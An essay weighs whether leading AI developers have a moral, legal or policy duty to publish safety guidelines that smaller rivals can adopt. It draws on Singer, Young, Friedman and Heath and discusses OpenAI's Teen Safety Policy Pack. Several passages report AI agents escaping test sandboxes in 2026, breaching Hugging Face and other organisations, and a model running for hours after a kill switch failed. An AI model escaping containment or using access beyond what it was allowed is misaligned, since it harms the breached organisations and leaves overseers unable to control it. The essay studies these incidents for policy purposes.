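# Whether a leading AI developer has a responsibility to publish safety guidelines that smaller competitors can adopt

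## The companies, the documents and the question

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Each product runs on a model, a program that acquires its abilities by training on very large amounts of text and other data instead of following rules written by engineers, so developers find out much of what a model can do, and how it fails, by testing it once training is under way. The company with the most capable model is therefore likely to meet a new danger before other companies have a model in which they could observe it.

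Leading AI companies publish some of what they learn, including policies on dangerous capabilities, rules for model behaviour, tests and accounts of accidents. Whether they have a responsibility to do so, and in a form that smaller competitors can adopt, is a question of ethics, law and public policy. It became a practical question in 2026. *AI Round-Up* (2026), a summary of the month by the London law firm Fladgate, reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September that models had broken out of closed test environments, or sandboxes, and that some had reached live systems. A company with a tenth as many engineers can expect similar trouble if it trains a similar model.

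### Leading and smaller developers

A leading developer is a company whose AI models are among the most capable available and which has a large share of the field's revenue, staff and computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google clearly qualify. It is less certain which other companies do. Fladgate lists four leading laboratories: those three and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* names six companies that met US officials in December 2026 as signatories of a voluntary White House accord on AI safety: SpaceX, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, which is best known for making chips.

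A smaller developer is a company that trains, adapts or deploys AI models and has far less money, staff and computing power than a leading developer. The term covers two groups with different needs.

Some smaller developers, such as Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral, are rivals that train large models of their own. Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI systems to businesses and governments, employs more than 800 people, according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*. In a press release on the same funding round, Cohere (2026) valued itself at 35.7 billion Canadian dollars and reported 300 customers. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said the money would make it the largest AI company outside the United States, which can only be true if one leaves out general technology groups such as China's Alibaba. A "smaller" developer can therefore be very large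 by the standards of most industries.

Many more firms build on models that other companies have trained. A software firm may rent access to a leading developer's model and use it in a customer service chat. It may also download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and adapt it by training it further on its own data. Such a firm can have five employees, and it may compete with a leading developer in products but not in training large models.

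Because of this difference, a publication can be valuable to one smaller developer and nearly useless to another. Cohere or Mistral has to know when a model in training has become dangerous and how to keep thieves from copying it. The firm with the chat service mostly needs to know how to instruct the model, which requests to block and what to do after a failure. It inherits some of the original developer's safeguards if it rents the model, but may weaken them without noticing if it adapts an open-weight one.

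### Five kinds of safety guideline

The question requires a broad definition of a safety guideline as any document or tool that shows a developer how to find, reduce or report the risks of an AI system. Five kinds are common, and they differ considerably in how much work they leave to the reader.

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply when it finds them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Most of them use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises further safeguards. The company picks a threat, such as help with making a biological weapon, and describes the level of help that would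 make the threat serious. It then tests its models against that description at set times and adds safeguards if a model reaches that level.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, classes a model as "High" in biology and chemistry if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat counts as "Critical", and OpenAI also requires safeguards during its development.

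All twelve frameworks include measures to limit misuse after release, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's framework has neither. It covers risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation, unlawful discrimination and insecure code, which are more relevant to its customers' daily business than novel pathogens are. A smaller developer that copied a leading developer's framework would copy that company's choice of risks along with its methods.

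Rules for model behaviour set out how the model should answer, for both the model and the people who train it, whereas a frontier safety framework covers the company's own conduct. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, includes rules on which instructions the model should follow when those from OpenAI, a business customer and a user conflict.

A ready-made content policy is narrower. It defines the material a system should block or flag, in wording that a person or an automatic filter can apply to a given message. Meta's Llama Guard, a filter model that developers can download, comes with a list of hazard categories that they can keep or change.

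Testing tools let a developer measure a risk rather than just read about it. A smaller company can run LAB-Bench, an open-source set of biology questions, on its own model. METR notes that Anthropic used it to assess Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, and also ran trials to see how much access to the model helped novices. Downloading the questions gives a company only the cheaper part of that assessment, because the trials require recruits, supervision and expert judgement.

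Finally, incident reports describe what went wrong. The best-known recent case involves AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it emerged in the summer of 2026 that OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Even a short report can be useful. Fladgate mentions an incident on 20 September in which an automatic kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Anyone who relies on a similar switch would want to know why it failed.

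In CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calls accidents with new technology unavoidable and asks for a culture of "transparent reporting" about them. But after an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, the government called the company's disclosure inadequate, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Piper Alderman. Fladgate cites a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving agents, so the public record is likely to include only a small selection of them.

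### From the first framework to a call for shared thresholds

Nearly all of this is recent. Six dates give the outline.

- September 2023: Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks of their own, and METR counts four more that joined later.
- September 2025: California enacted Senate Bill 53, one of the first laws to oblige large developers of frontier models to publish a framework.
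- July 2026: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and other leading developers disclosed containment failures of their own in the months that followed.
- 15 September 2026: OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, an organisation that would write shared rules for the industry, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported.
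- 30 November 2026: OpenAI called on other leading developers to agree on shared capability thresholds and to pass each one only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards.

The last step changes what a company might have to publish. A 2023-style framework describes one company's thresholds. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes thresholds that several developers would share, the first of which would depend on whether a developer can still monitor its model reliably. Shared thresholds require a shared measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other tests.

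Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability *p* to each fragment that actually comes next. The average of −log *p* over the whole text is called the cross-entropy loss, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of ten, and a lower figure means better prediction. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for the measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He published some of the company's internal figures with the essay, while granting that they would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

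OpenAI gives both a commercial and a safety reason for wanting common rules. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage while it could not tell whether other laboratories were holding to comparable standards. It addresses its appeal to "every frontier lab", meaning its peers. It also says it wants many companies to be able to succeed in the field, but its statement contains no offer to help a company of Cohere's size, let alone a firm of five people, meet the standards.

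### Three questions that often run together

People who argue about such publications tend to mix up three questions. Would a leading developer wrong anyone by keeping its safety knowledge to itself? Does the law require it to publish? And is publishing good policy, for the company or for the public, regardless of any obligation?

Whether a developer has a moral duty to publish, whether the law requires it to, and whether the law should require it are separate questions. Under California's law, a large frontier developer must "clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its own models, whether or not it had a moral duty to publish before the law existed. The Australian government announced a similar requirement on 10 November 2026, together with a duty to notify it rapidly of incidents, though Piper Alderman points out that the announcement included neither draft legislation nor thresholds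 for deciding which companies would be covered. Elsewhere, a company may be legally free not to publish but still be wrong not to. It is also possible that leading developers have a duty to share their safety knowledge with smaller ones, but that a law enforcing this duty would be a mistake, for instance because companies would respond with vague documents that their lawyers had written to limit legal risk.

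Much of what the companies say addresses the policy question, even where it sounds like ethics. Pachocki, for example, concludes that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs the advantage his figures give competitors. That is a judgement about consequences, and he could make it without believing that OpenAI owes its rivals anything.

The critics do not always dispute a duty to publish. In a September blog post quoted by The Straits Times, Gomez accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies deciding who writes them and who takes part. In November, Cohere and Mistral joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security, an international declaration described in BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.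 Its signatories agreed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of frontier models and to develop common technical standards. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, comes closer to denying a duty towards other developers. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports Meta's position that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products.

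Answering the legal, policy and moral questions takes different evidence. What the law requires depends on the statute and its definitions. Whether publication is good policy depends largely on whether smaller developers adopt what leading ones publish, whether doing so makes them safer, and how much the same material helps them build more capable models. The moral question is about what a company's knowledge, power and past conduct commit it to. The practical facts matter here too, since it is hard to see the point of a duty to publish something no one could use.

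A developer can publish what it does without publishing something that others can apply. In its framework, Amazon promises that when a model crosses a critical threshold "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". A regulator or customer can hold Amazon to that promise, but a competitor with a model near the same threshold cannot learn from it which safeguards to apply. The intended reader also matters. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave four outside evaluators access to its laboratories, and one of them, Goodfire, will publish what it discovers about models during training. ITPro adds that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, so outsiders may find the published results hard to use.

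Perplexity figures lie somewhere in between. OpenAI's figures show the company's progress, but a competitor can compare its own model with them only if it measures on the same text and adjusts in the same way for how each model splits text into fragments. A benchmark such as LAB-Bench can help a competitor without revealing anything about the conduct of the company that uses it. A leading developer could therefore comply fully with a law on published frameworks without giving a ten-person firm anything it could apply immediately.

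## Why leadership might create a duty to publish

A leading developer may do wrong by keeping its safety knowledge private, even where the law allows it. Five arguments support this view. In each, a general moral premise and a factual claim about the developer together imply that it ought to publish at least part of that knowledge.

| Ground | Moral premise | Claim about the leading developer |
|---|---|---|
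| Capacity | Whoever can prevent serious harm at small cost ought to do so | It can make other companies' models safer by publishing, and publishing costs it little |
| Contribution | Whoever helps to create a danger ought to help reduce it | Its models, methods or conduct have added to the risk |
| Special knowledge | Whoever knows of a serious danger that others are unlikely to notice ought to warn them | It has seen failures that other developers have not |
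| Benefit | Whoever gains from a shared effort ought to contribute to it | It built its models on research that others published |
| Promise | Whoever makes a serious promise ought to keep it | It has publicly undertaken to share safety research |

The arguments can succeed or fail independently of one another. They also support different duties, because a company that must keep a promise may need to publish different material, for different readers, than one that must warn of a danger.

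### What a company can prevent and what it has caused

The best-known argument that the ability to help creates a duty to help concerns famine relief. Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people in East Bengal. He argues that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He also gives a weaker version, in which we ought to do it only if we sacrifice nothing morally significant. Both versions require someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond to wade in, because muddy clothes matter very little compared with a life.

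Singer denies that distance or the number of other people who could help reduces the duty. A passer-by has to rescue a child drowning in a pond even if others nearby do nothing. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could not excuse its silence about a danger by pointing out that Google knew of it too. What others have already done does matter, since people who give later can see how much is still needed. If Google has published a good test for the danger, a second one from OpenAI may add very little.

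If a leading developer has a duty to publish safety guidelines, it owes that duty to the people at risk, who are mostly a smaller developer's customers and strangers. The smaller developer receives the guidelines, but it is a poor match for the drowning child because it chose to build or adapt a model and hopes to make money from it. Even if nobody has to rescue a competitor from its own business decisions, the leading developer could still have a duty to the people those decisions put at risk.

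Singer's argument supports whatever prevents the most harm for the least sacrifice. Open publication usually reaches the most people, and a company that thinks its safety practices are the best in the industry would have to describe them in enough detail for others to copy. Stating that it tests its models rigorously would not prevent any harm. In a later postscript, Singer adds that nobody has to give aid that is unlikely to work. To benefit, a five-person firm might need a short checklist or an hour with an engineer, so the duty could go beyond publishing.

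Much depends on what counts as a small sacrifice. Writing up a test takes a leading developer little effort, but losing its lead might be a large sacrifice, and a company that believes its leadership makes the world safer will regard that lead as morally significant. Singer's weaker principle would then allow it to publish almost nothing. He concedes in the postscript that this version makes the duty too easy to avoid. Under the stronger principle, the company would need evidence to show that losing some of its lead would be about as bad as the harm it could prevent.

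*What AI companies should do*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, recommends sharing safety research as a public good, so that powerful AI is safer even if another laboratory develops it. It makes exceptions for research that also improves capabilities and for safeguards that work better in secret, though a company could share some of this work with other laboratories only. These exceptions may be sensible, but a small firm excluded from that sharing would not benefit from the work.

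Contribution, unlike capacity, depends on what the company has done. Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, describes the ordinary way of assigning responsibility as a liability model, in which we look for someone whose voluntary and adequately informed actions caused the harm. This approach fits a developer that releases an open-weight model with a known weakness. The developer ought to tell the firms that adapt the model about the weakness, any repair it has found, and any safeguards that their further training may remove. It would owe this to everyone who builds on the model and to the people their products affect. It would not have to explain how it protects itself from dangers it did not help create.

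A more ambitious version of the argument holds that a leading developer adds to the danger from every company's models, for instance by showing that a new capability is possible or by releasing products so fast that others hurry to keep up. Companies tend to reply that someone else would have done the same. Barry and Ferracioli, in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, give an example that makes this a poor excuse. Two people each light a fire, the fires join and burn down a house, and both people are liable even though either fire alone would have burned it down. It is harder to show that a leading developer contributed to the danger at all, because a large market share does not prove that its conduct made a smaller developer's model more dangerous.

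### Knowing first

A driver who finds that a bridge has collapsed ought to stop the cars behind her, because she knows of a serious danger, the other drivers are unlikely to see it in time, and warning them takes little effort. She ought to do this even though she did not damage the bridge and may lack the money and tools to repair it.

Leading developers often know about a danger before others do, since they tend to meet new failures first. This knowledge obliges a company to publish sooner than its capacity to develop guidelines might, but also to publish less. A useful warning states what the model did, under which conditions, and what, if anything, stopped it. It can fit on a page and requires no new research or manual.

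The company should warn everyone who faces the danger, such as ten laboratories that run the same kind of test or every firm that uses a certain tool. If an attacker could use the description, the company should first tell the people who can fix the weakness, then publish. The duty to warn ends once the danger is common knowledge.

On the liability model that Young describes, ignorance reduces responsibility only if it is excusable. If a developer skipped a standard test in order to have nothing to report, its ignorance would not be excusable and would not reduce its responsibility.

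### Shared research and public promises

Every leading developer has built on work that others gave away. The T in OpenAI's GPT models stands for transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. People who benefit from a cooperative practice without ever contributing to it treat the contributors unfairly, and a company that reads others' papers but publishes none of its own seems to do this.

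This argument has a gap, however, because a gift does not normally oblige the recipient to give something back, and publishing a paper is not the same as lending it. The case for an obligation is stronger where companies knowingly join a practice that depends on mutual sharing, such as a scheme in which members report accidents to one another. Even then, their obligation is to the field as a whole, and they could meet it with a dataset, a programming tool or a paper on faster training, so the argument does not support a duty to publish safety work in particular. It also applies to Cohere, Mistral and anyone else who has profited from the same research, in proportion to what they gained.

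In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI committed itself to research on making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe and to "driving the broad adoption of such research across the AI community". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, while "increasing the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research".

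"Broad adoption" is a more demanding aim than publication, because research must be in a usable form before anyone can adopt it. "The AI community" surely includes companies of Cohere's size. The sentence about standards research is weaker because it only states an expectation, although it appears under a general commitment to provide public goods. The Charter's most specific clause does nothing for a company that is far behind, because it covers a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI will stop competing with such a project and start helping it.

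In *Our principles*, a more recent statement than the Charter, Altman (2026) says OpenAI will work with other companies on new risks, but he does not repeat the Charter's pledge to promote the adoption of safety research. He also promises to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change. He does not withdraw the Charter, so OpenAI either still has to keep its pledge or owes the public an explanation for dropping it.

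Promises are a limited basis for a general duty because they bind only the companies that make them. OpenAI's Charter, for example, does not bind Google. A company that expected the public to hold it to its word might also promise less.

### Young's social connection model

Young, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, thought that the liability model left out an important kind of responsibility. Her main example was the clothing trade. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which dealt with an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, which relied on many small factories and on people sewing at home. The workers at the end of such chains often worked in terrible conditions. Some factory owners broke the law and deserved blame, but blaming them did not account for the whole system, in which retailers pressed for low prices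 and shoppers bought the clothes.

Young proposes that everyone whose actions contribute to a process that produces injustice shares a responsibility to change that process. This responsibility is forward-looking and does not imply guilt, and people can fulfill it only by acting together. It applies to structural injustice, which exists when many people's combined actions put large groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while giving others power or abundant resources.

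An AI accident is not automatically an injustice in this sense, so anyone who applies the model to AI has to argue, for example, that competition between developers exposes large groups to dangers they did not choose and cannot control, while enriching a few companies. A reader who thinks the public has accepted these risks in return for useful products will disagree, and on that view the model does not apply.

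People can share a responsibility unequally. The fuller version of Young's paper, published in 2006, begins to explain how people should work out their own share. Barry and Ferracioli list the four considerations she settled on: power, privilege, interest and the ability to act with others.

Leading developers have considerable power over other companies' practices because they set the rules for firms that rent their models and decide what information those firms receive. They are also privileged, since they take a large share of the field's revenue and could afford to change how it works. Their collective ability is high because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already working on a standards body, while several hundred small firms with no common organisation would find it much harder to act together.

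Interest in the outcome also gives some responsibility to groups other than the leading developer. Young observes that garment workers have the strongest interest in ending sweatshop conditions and share the responsibility for doing so. In AI, the corresponding groups are the public and smaller developers that need usable safety information. They would also have responsibilities, such as saying what they need, trying out the guidelines they receive and reporting where these fail.

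Under the model, a leading developer can choose how to meet its responsibility and does not have to publish any particular document. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* (Gunnemyr, 2020) compares this to a parent's responsibility to make sure that a child learns to swim, where the parent can decide how and when. The developer could therefore publish its methods, pay for an independent standards body or campaign for a law. But it should not design the arrangement alone. Young cites research finding that factory monitoring schemes run by employers without meaningful worker involvement often failed or did harm. Gomez makes a similar complaint about a few companies deciding who writes the guardrails.

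Gunnemyr also doubts that taking part in a harmful process creates the responsibility. He imagines people who have no connection with child prostitution and do not profit from it, but who could reduce it considerably. They seem to have a responsibility to act, but Young's model implies that they have none. He suggests that participation appears to matter because most participants also cause the injustice, benefit from it, have ties to its victims or can do something about it.

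### Whether market position matters in itself

The duty may not depend on leadership either. Suppose a twelve-person firm with hardly any revenue discovers that AI agents can escape a test environment used by most of the industry. The firm ought to warn the other users quickly, including the leading developers. Its tiny market share does not weaken that duty, although it may limit what else the firm has to do. Nobody could expect it to write a manual for the whole industry.

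Now suppose another company has the largest revenue in the field because it sells someone else's model to its existing software customers. It has never run a serious safety test, knows of no danger that others have missed, and has no safety methods to share. It may well have other duties, since it can afford to pay for research, exposes millions of customers to the model, and may be at fault for having tested nothing. But it would be strange to say it must publish safety guidelines, because anything it wrote would be guesswork.

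In both cases the answer depends on knowledge, capacity and contribution, and market position matters only as evidence. A leading developer probably knows things that smaller companies do not, and probably has the resources to explain them. A legislator who cannot see inside companies may reasonably use size as a stand-in for knowledge, but a moral judgement should rest on the facts where they are available.

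Other companies may copy the market leader simply because it leads, making its practices the default whether or not they are good. If so, the leader has a reason to be careful about what it publishes and to correct its mistakes publicly. But this reason comes from its influence over others, a form of capacity that a respected university or a government testing institute could also have.

### What managers owe to owners and rivals

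Some objections to a duty to publish concern the role of a business. In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman argued that an executive is the agent of the company's owners and has to run it as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". He compared an executive who spends company money on a social purpose with an official who imposes a tax and then decides how to spend it. Friedman objected that nobody elected the executive to do this and that he may be bad at it, since an expert in running a company doesn't necessarily know what will reduce inflation. By this reasoning, a chief executive who hands an expensive safety method to a competitor is giving away the shareholders' property.

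This point concerns what managers may do on behalf of owners, and it leaves open what the owners themselves owe to others. If it would be wrong for owners to stay silent about a serious danger, hiring a manager to stay silent for them does not make it acceptable. Friedman also requires competition "without deception" or fraud, which rules out misleading customers about a known failure. According to the Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal's *Book Reviews*, both critics and defenders have misread the stockholder theory of business ethics as allowing managers to do anything legal for profit.

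His question about expertise is also much weaker here. An AI company may know little about inflation, but it can know more than any government department about how its own models fail.

Friedman also accepts that people may found a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as a hospital, and that its managers should then serve that purpose. OpenAI's Charter says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", so an investor who has read it could hardly be surprised if the company shared safety research at some cost to its profits. This reply does not cover an ordinary company whose owners want only a return. For such a company, Friedman's argument remains a serious objection to the most expensive duties that might follow from its capacity to help, such as lending engineers to a competitor for months, but it is a weak objection to sharing a one-page warning.

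The philosopher Joseph Heath is more interested in what rivals owe one another. In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), he distinguishes dealings in a market, which are competitive, from dealings inside an organisation, where people have to cooperate. He criticises writers on business ethics who apply one moral code to both. Heath argues that competition permits more self-interested behaviour than other settings do, but also limits the strategies a company may use. For example, OpenAI may take Cohere's customers by selling a better model, even though Cohere would rather it did not.

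Heath derives the limits from the purpose of markets, which he takes to be efficiency. An outcome is efficient in his sense (Pareto efficient) if nobody could become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Competition leads to such outcomes under certain conditions. When those conditions are missing, a company can increase its profits without making the market work any better, perhaps by hiding a defect from buyers or leaving other people to pay for its pollution. *The Corporation's Place in Society* (Rauterberg, 2016) explains that Heath forbids managers to serve shareholders by exploiting such market failures.

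A duty not to exploit market failures would require a leading developer to tell customers about serious dangers in its models that they could not detect themselves. It would also forbid the developer to run cheap, badly isolated tests and leave outsiders to bear the damage. Its duties to a rival are weaker. If Cohere's model harmed the public because Cohere lacked a safety method that OpenAI had, there would be a market failure, but OpenAI would not necessarily be exploiting it. OpenAI would come closer to exploiting it if it kept the method secret in the hope that an accident would drive Cohere's customers away. Competition law has rules on when a company must deal with a rival, but they do not settle this moral question.

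Efficiency is also an uncertain guide to whether a company should share its safety methods. Any number of companies can use a method once it exists, without using it up, so spreading it is efficient. But a company that can never earn anything from such methods may develop fewer of them. Efficiency may also be too narrow a standard. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (Endörfer and Larue, 2022) argues that Heath's approach does not rule out significant harms even in an ideally competitive market, and that in real markets it requires either too much or too little. A company could therefore meet Heath's standard and still have reason to do more, if it could easily prevent a disaster or knows of a danger that others do not.

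### Generosity, public authority and competence

Publishing might also be admirable without being obligatory. Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good to do but not wrong to omit. The usual example from industry is Volvo, which in 1959 introduced a three-point seat belt designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin and, by its own account, let other manufacturers use the patent for free. People praise Volvo for this, but few would have accused it of wrongdoing if it had charged a modest fee.

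The comparison with AI is imperfect because a patent describes the invention publicly. Other carmakers could read how Bohlin's seat belt worked whether or not Volvo let them copy it, and by letting them, Volvo gave up licence fees. A leading AI developer that keeps a safety method secret withholds the knowledge itself, and a smaller company cannot offer to pay for a method it does not know exists.

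Leading developers would also not be acting generously if they published something to keep a promise or to warn people about a danger they had seen. The objection is most serious for the argument from capacity, which could require a company to give away one expensive discovery after another. Singer answers that people customarily draw the line between duty and charity in the wrong place. Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson, as he reads them, held that a moral code must not demand much more than ordinary people will do, because they may then stop obeying it altogether. Singer replies that what people are willing to do depends partly on what others expect of them. Where giving 5 per cent of one's income counts as very generous, a proposal to give half sounds absurd. AI companies might likewise share more if their peers and customers treated sharing as normal, but Singer offers no evidence about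 how companies behave.

Another objection is that only public authorities should set safety rules. Friedman complains that a businessman who pursues social goals makes himself legislator, executive and jurist at once. Altman writes in *Our principles* that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes, not from AI laboratories alone. A leading developer that issues guidelines to an industry may seem to take over the job of parliaments and regulators.

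A company that reports a failure or publishes a test gives legislators and competitors evidence to judge, without setting a rule for anyone. The objection that companies should not set rules for others is much more persuasive against the shared thresholds that OpenAI proposed in November 2026, since these would determine when other companies may go ahead with more powerful models. Even there, the objection supports public control over the thresholds and gives no company a reason to keep its evidence private. Singer met a similar argument from people who gave nothing to famine relief because they said it was the government's job. He answered that they would have to show how their refusal would make the government act. A developer that withheld a warning until the law required one would likewise have to show how its silence would make the government act.

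The company with the most capable models is not necessarily the best at safety. OpenAI was among the leaders in capability when it paused training for safety reasons in September 2026. If smaller companies copy a flawed practice from a leading developer, they all acquire the same flaw. They may also stop looking for alternatives, although several approaches together are more likely to reveal a danger than any one alone.

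This is a good reason for leading developers to be modest about telling others what to do, but not to stay silent, because a company can be bad at containing an agent and still be the first to learn what an uncontained agent does. It should publish that evidence, say how thoroughly it has tested its own remedy, and leave others free to find a better one. If a university or a smaller developer already has a better method, the leading developer should adopt it, and whoever developed the method has the same reason to publish it.

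### The test incidents of 2026

The escapes from test environments in 2026 provide a case for examining these grounds. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In September, Google and Meta confirmed that their models had also escaped.

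In the longest of these cases, at least about three months passed between the first breach and the public disclosure. A duty to warn begins when a company knows of the danger, or would know if it watched its tests with reasonable care, so the delay alone does not prove that Anthropic held back a warning for three months. A company that discovered an April breach only in July would have to explain why it had not noticed sooner, but failing to notice is a different fault from staying silent.

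The clearest duty in these cases comes from special knowledge. The first company to learn that its agents had crossed the boundary of a test knew something that other companies running such tests could use. It owed the organisations it had breached an immediate account, so that they could secure their systems. It also owed other developers, including smaller ones that test agents, a short notice of how the agents got out and how its engineers detected them. Details that would help an attacker could wait until the breached systems were secure.

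Contribution strengthens the company's duty to the breached organisations, because its own agents entered their systems, but adds little to its duty to its rivals. Capacity supports the same short notice, which would have taken little effort to write. Under Singer's stronger principle, the company could not delay the notice to avoid embarrassment, but it could take some time to establish the facts, because a mistaken account could lead engineers at other companies to look for the wrong fault.

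OpenAI's Charter applies less directly because a notice about an accident is not obviously safety research, although the lessons from a full investigation would be. The debt to the field's shared research is too general to settle what a company should disclose or when. On Young's model, the companies should set up a common way to report such failures and let smaller developers help design it. None of these arguments would have required a complete safety guideline within days.

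Nobody has shown that earlier publication would have prevented the later cases. Other developers may already have known that agents could escape, their test environments may have failed for different reasons, or their engineers may not have acted on a warning. But a duty to warn does not depend on such proof, just as the driver at the collapsed bridge has to wave down the next car even though it might have stopped in time without her.

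## What a smaller developer can use from a published guideline

A published guideline takes longer to use than a one-page warning about a broken test environment, which an engineer can act on the same day. The publisher wrote the guideline for a different model, product and staff, so a smaller developer has to adapt it to its own product, test whether the product follows it, act on the results and keep everything up to date.

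### From reading a rule to keeping it current

Reading a published guideline takes an engineer or product manager a few hours and needs no computing power. They have to work out what the guideline requires and what its licence allows. With a CC0 licence, the publisher gives up its copyright as far as the law permits, so anyone may copy and change the text. The Apache 2.0 licence, which is common for software, also allows changes and commercial use, but anyone who passes the material on must include the licence and keep certain notices. If a document has no licence, a company can follow its ideas but may need permission to reproduce its wording.

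Fitting the rule to a product takes the most judgement. "Dangerous advice" means different things in a cooking app and a service for nurses, and someone who knows the users has to decide what counts. On a subject such as eating disorders, the company also needs an expert, whom it probably doesn't employ. A licence that allowed copying but no changes would prevent the company from adapting the rule.

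To test the result, an engineer needs computing power and a set of messages with agreed correct answers. The set can be fairly small. If a filter wrongly blocks none of 300 harmless messages, the company can be 95 per cent confident that it blocks fewer than 1 per cent of such messages. A filter with a 1 per cent error rate would pass all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But the messages must resemble what users write, and someone has to label them by hand.

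Acting on the results mostly takes authority and time. Someone must be able to delay a release, and someone must answer users whose messages the filter blocked. In a small company, both jobs may fall to the founder, who usually wants the release to go ahead.

The company then has to repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the rule, and check for new versions of the guideline. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. A firm that copied the first version and never updated it would be following an outdated policy.

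### The Teen Safety Policy Pack

OpenAI did an unusually large share of the policy work for other companies when it released its Teen Safety Policy Pack in March 2026. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the pack's six policies for products that teenagers use, which cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods.

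Each policy is a prompt, a text that a developer gives to a model as its instructions. OpenAI wrote the policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight classifier that sorts text into categories. A traditional classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples but not on the policy behind the labels, so its developer has to retrain it when the policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the developer instead supplies the policy with each message, and the classifier returns a label and its reasoning. The developer can then change the policy by editing the text.

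OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* reproduces the policy on dangerous activities. The policy defines terms such as "facilitation" and sorts content into four groups: safe or educational discussion, promotion of a dangerous challenge, help with carrying one out, and risky procedures at home, such as removing a mole. Its examples are close to the line between allowed and forbidden content. For instance, a teenager may ask where to buy Benadryl, an allergy medicine, but not if they want it for an online overdose challenge.

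A developer picks a policy, uses it to label its own content and decides what each label should trigger, such as blocking a message or sending it to a person. OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* includes test messages for each policy, which OpenAI advises developers to rerun before they release an edited version. The pack comes under the Apache 2.0 licence and a usage policy, so a small firm may change both the policies and the tests.

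Smaller developers can also afford the hardware for the smaller version of the classifier, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*. It fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good gaming computer may have. The larger *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* needs an H100, a much more expensive data centre chip. Developers can also use the policies with other reasoning models, but they should repeat the tests because another model may classify borderline cases differently.

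Common Sense Media, which advises families on media and technology, and everyone.ai, which studies how AI affects children, helped choose the subjects, structure the prompts and refine the difficult cases. Common Sense Media's Robbie Torney said that without published guidelines, many developers start from scratch. Mathilde Cerioli of everyone.ai called content policies a first step, and her organisation has written its own policy on exclusivity and overreliance. Those risks develop over many conversations, so a filter that judges one message at a time would probably miss them.

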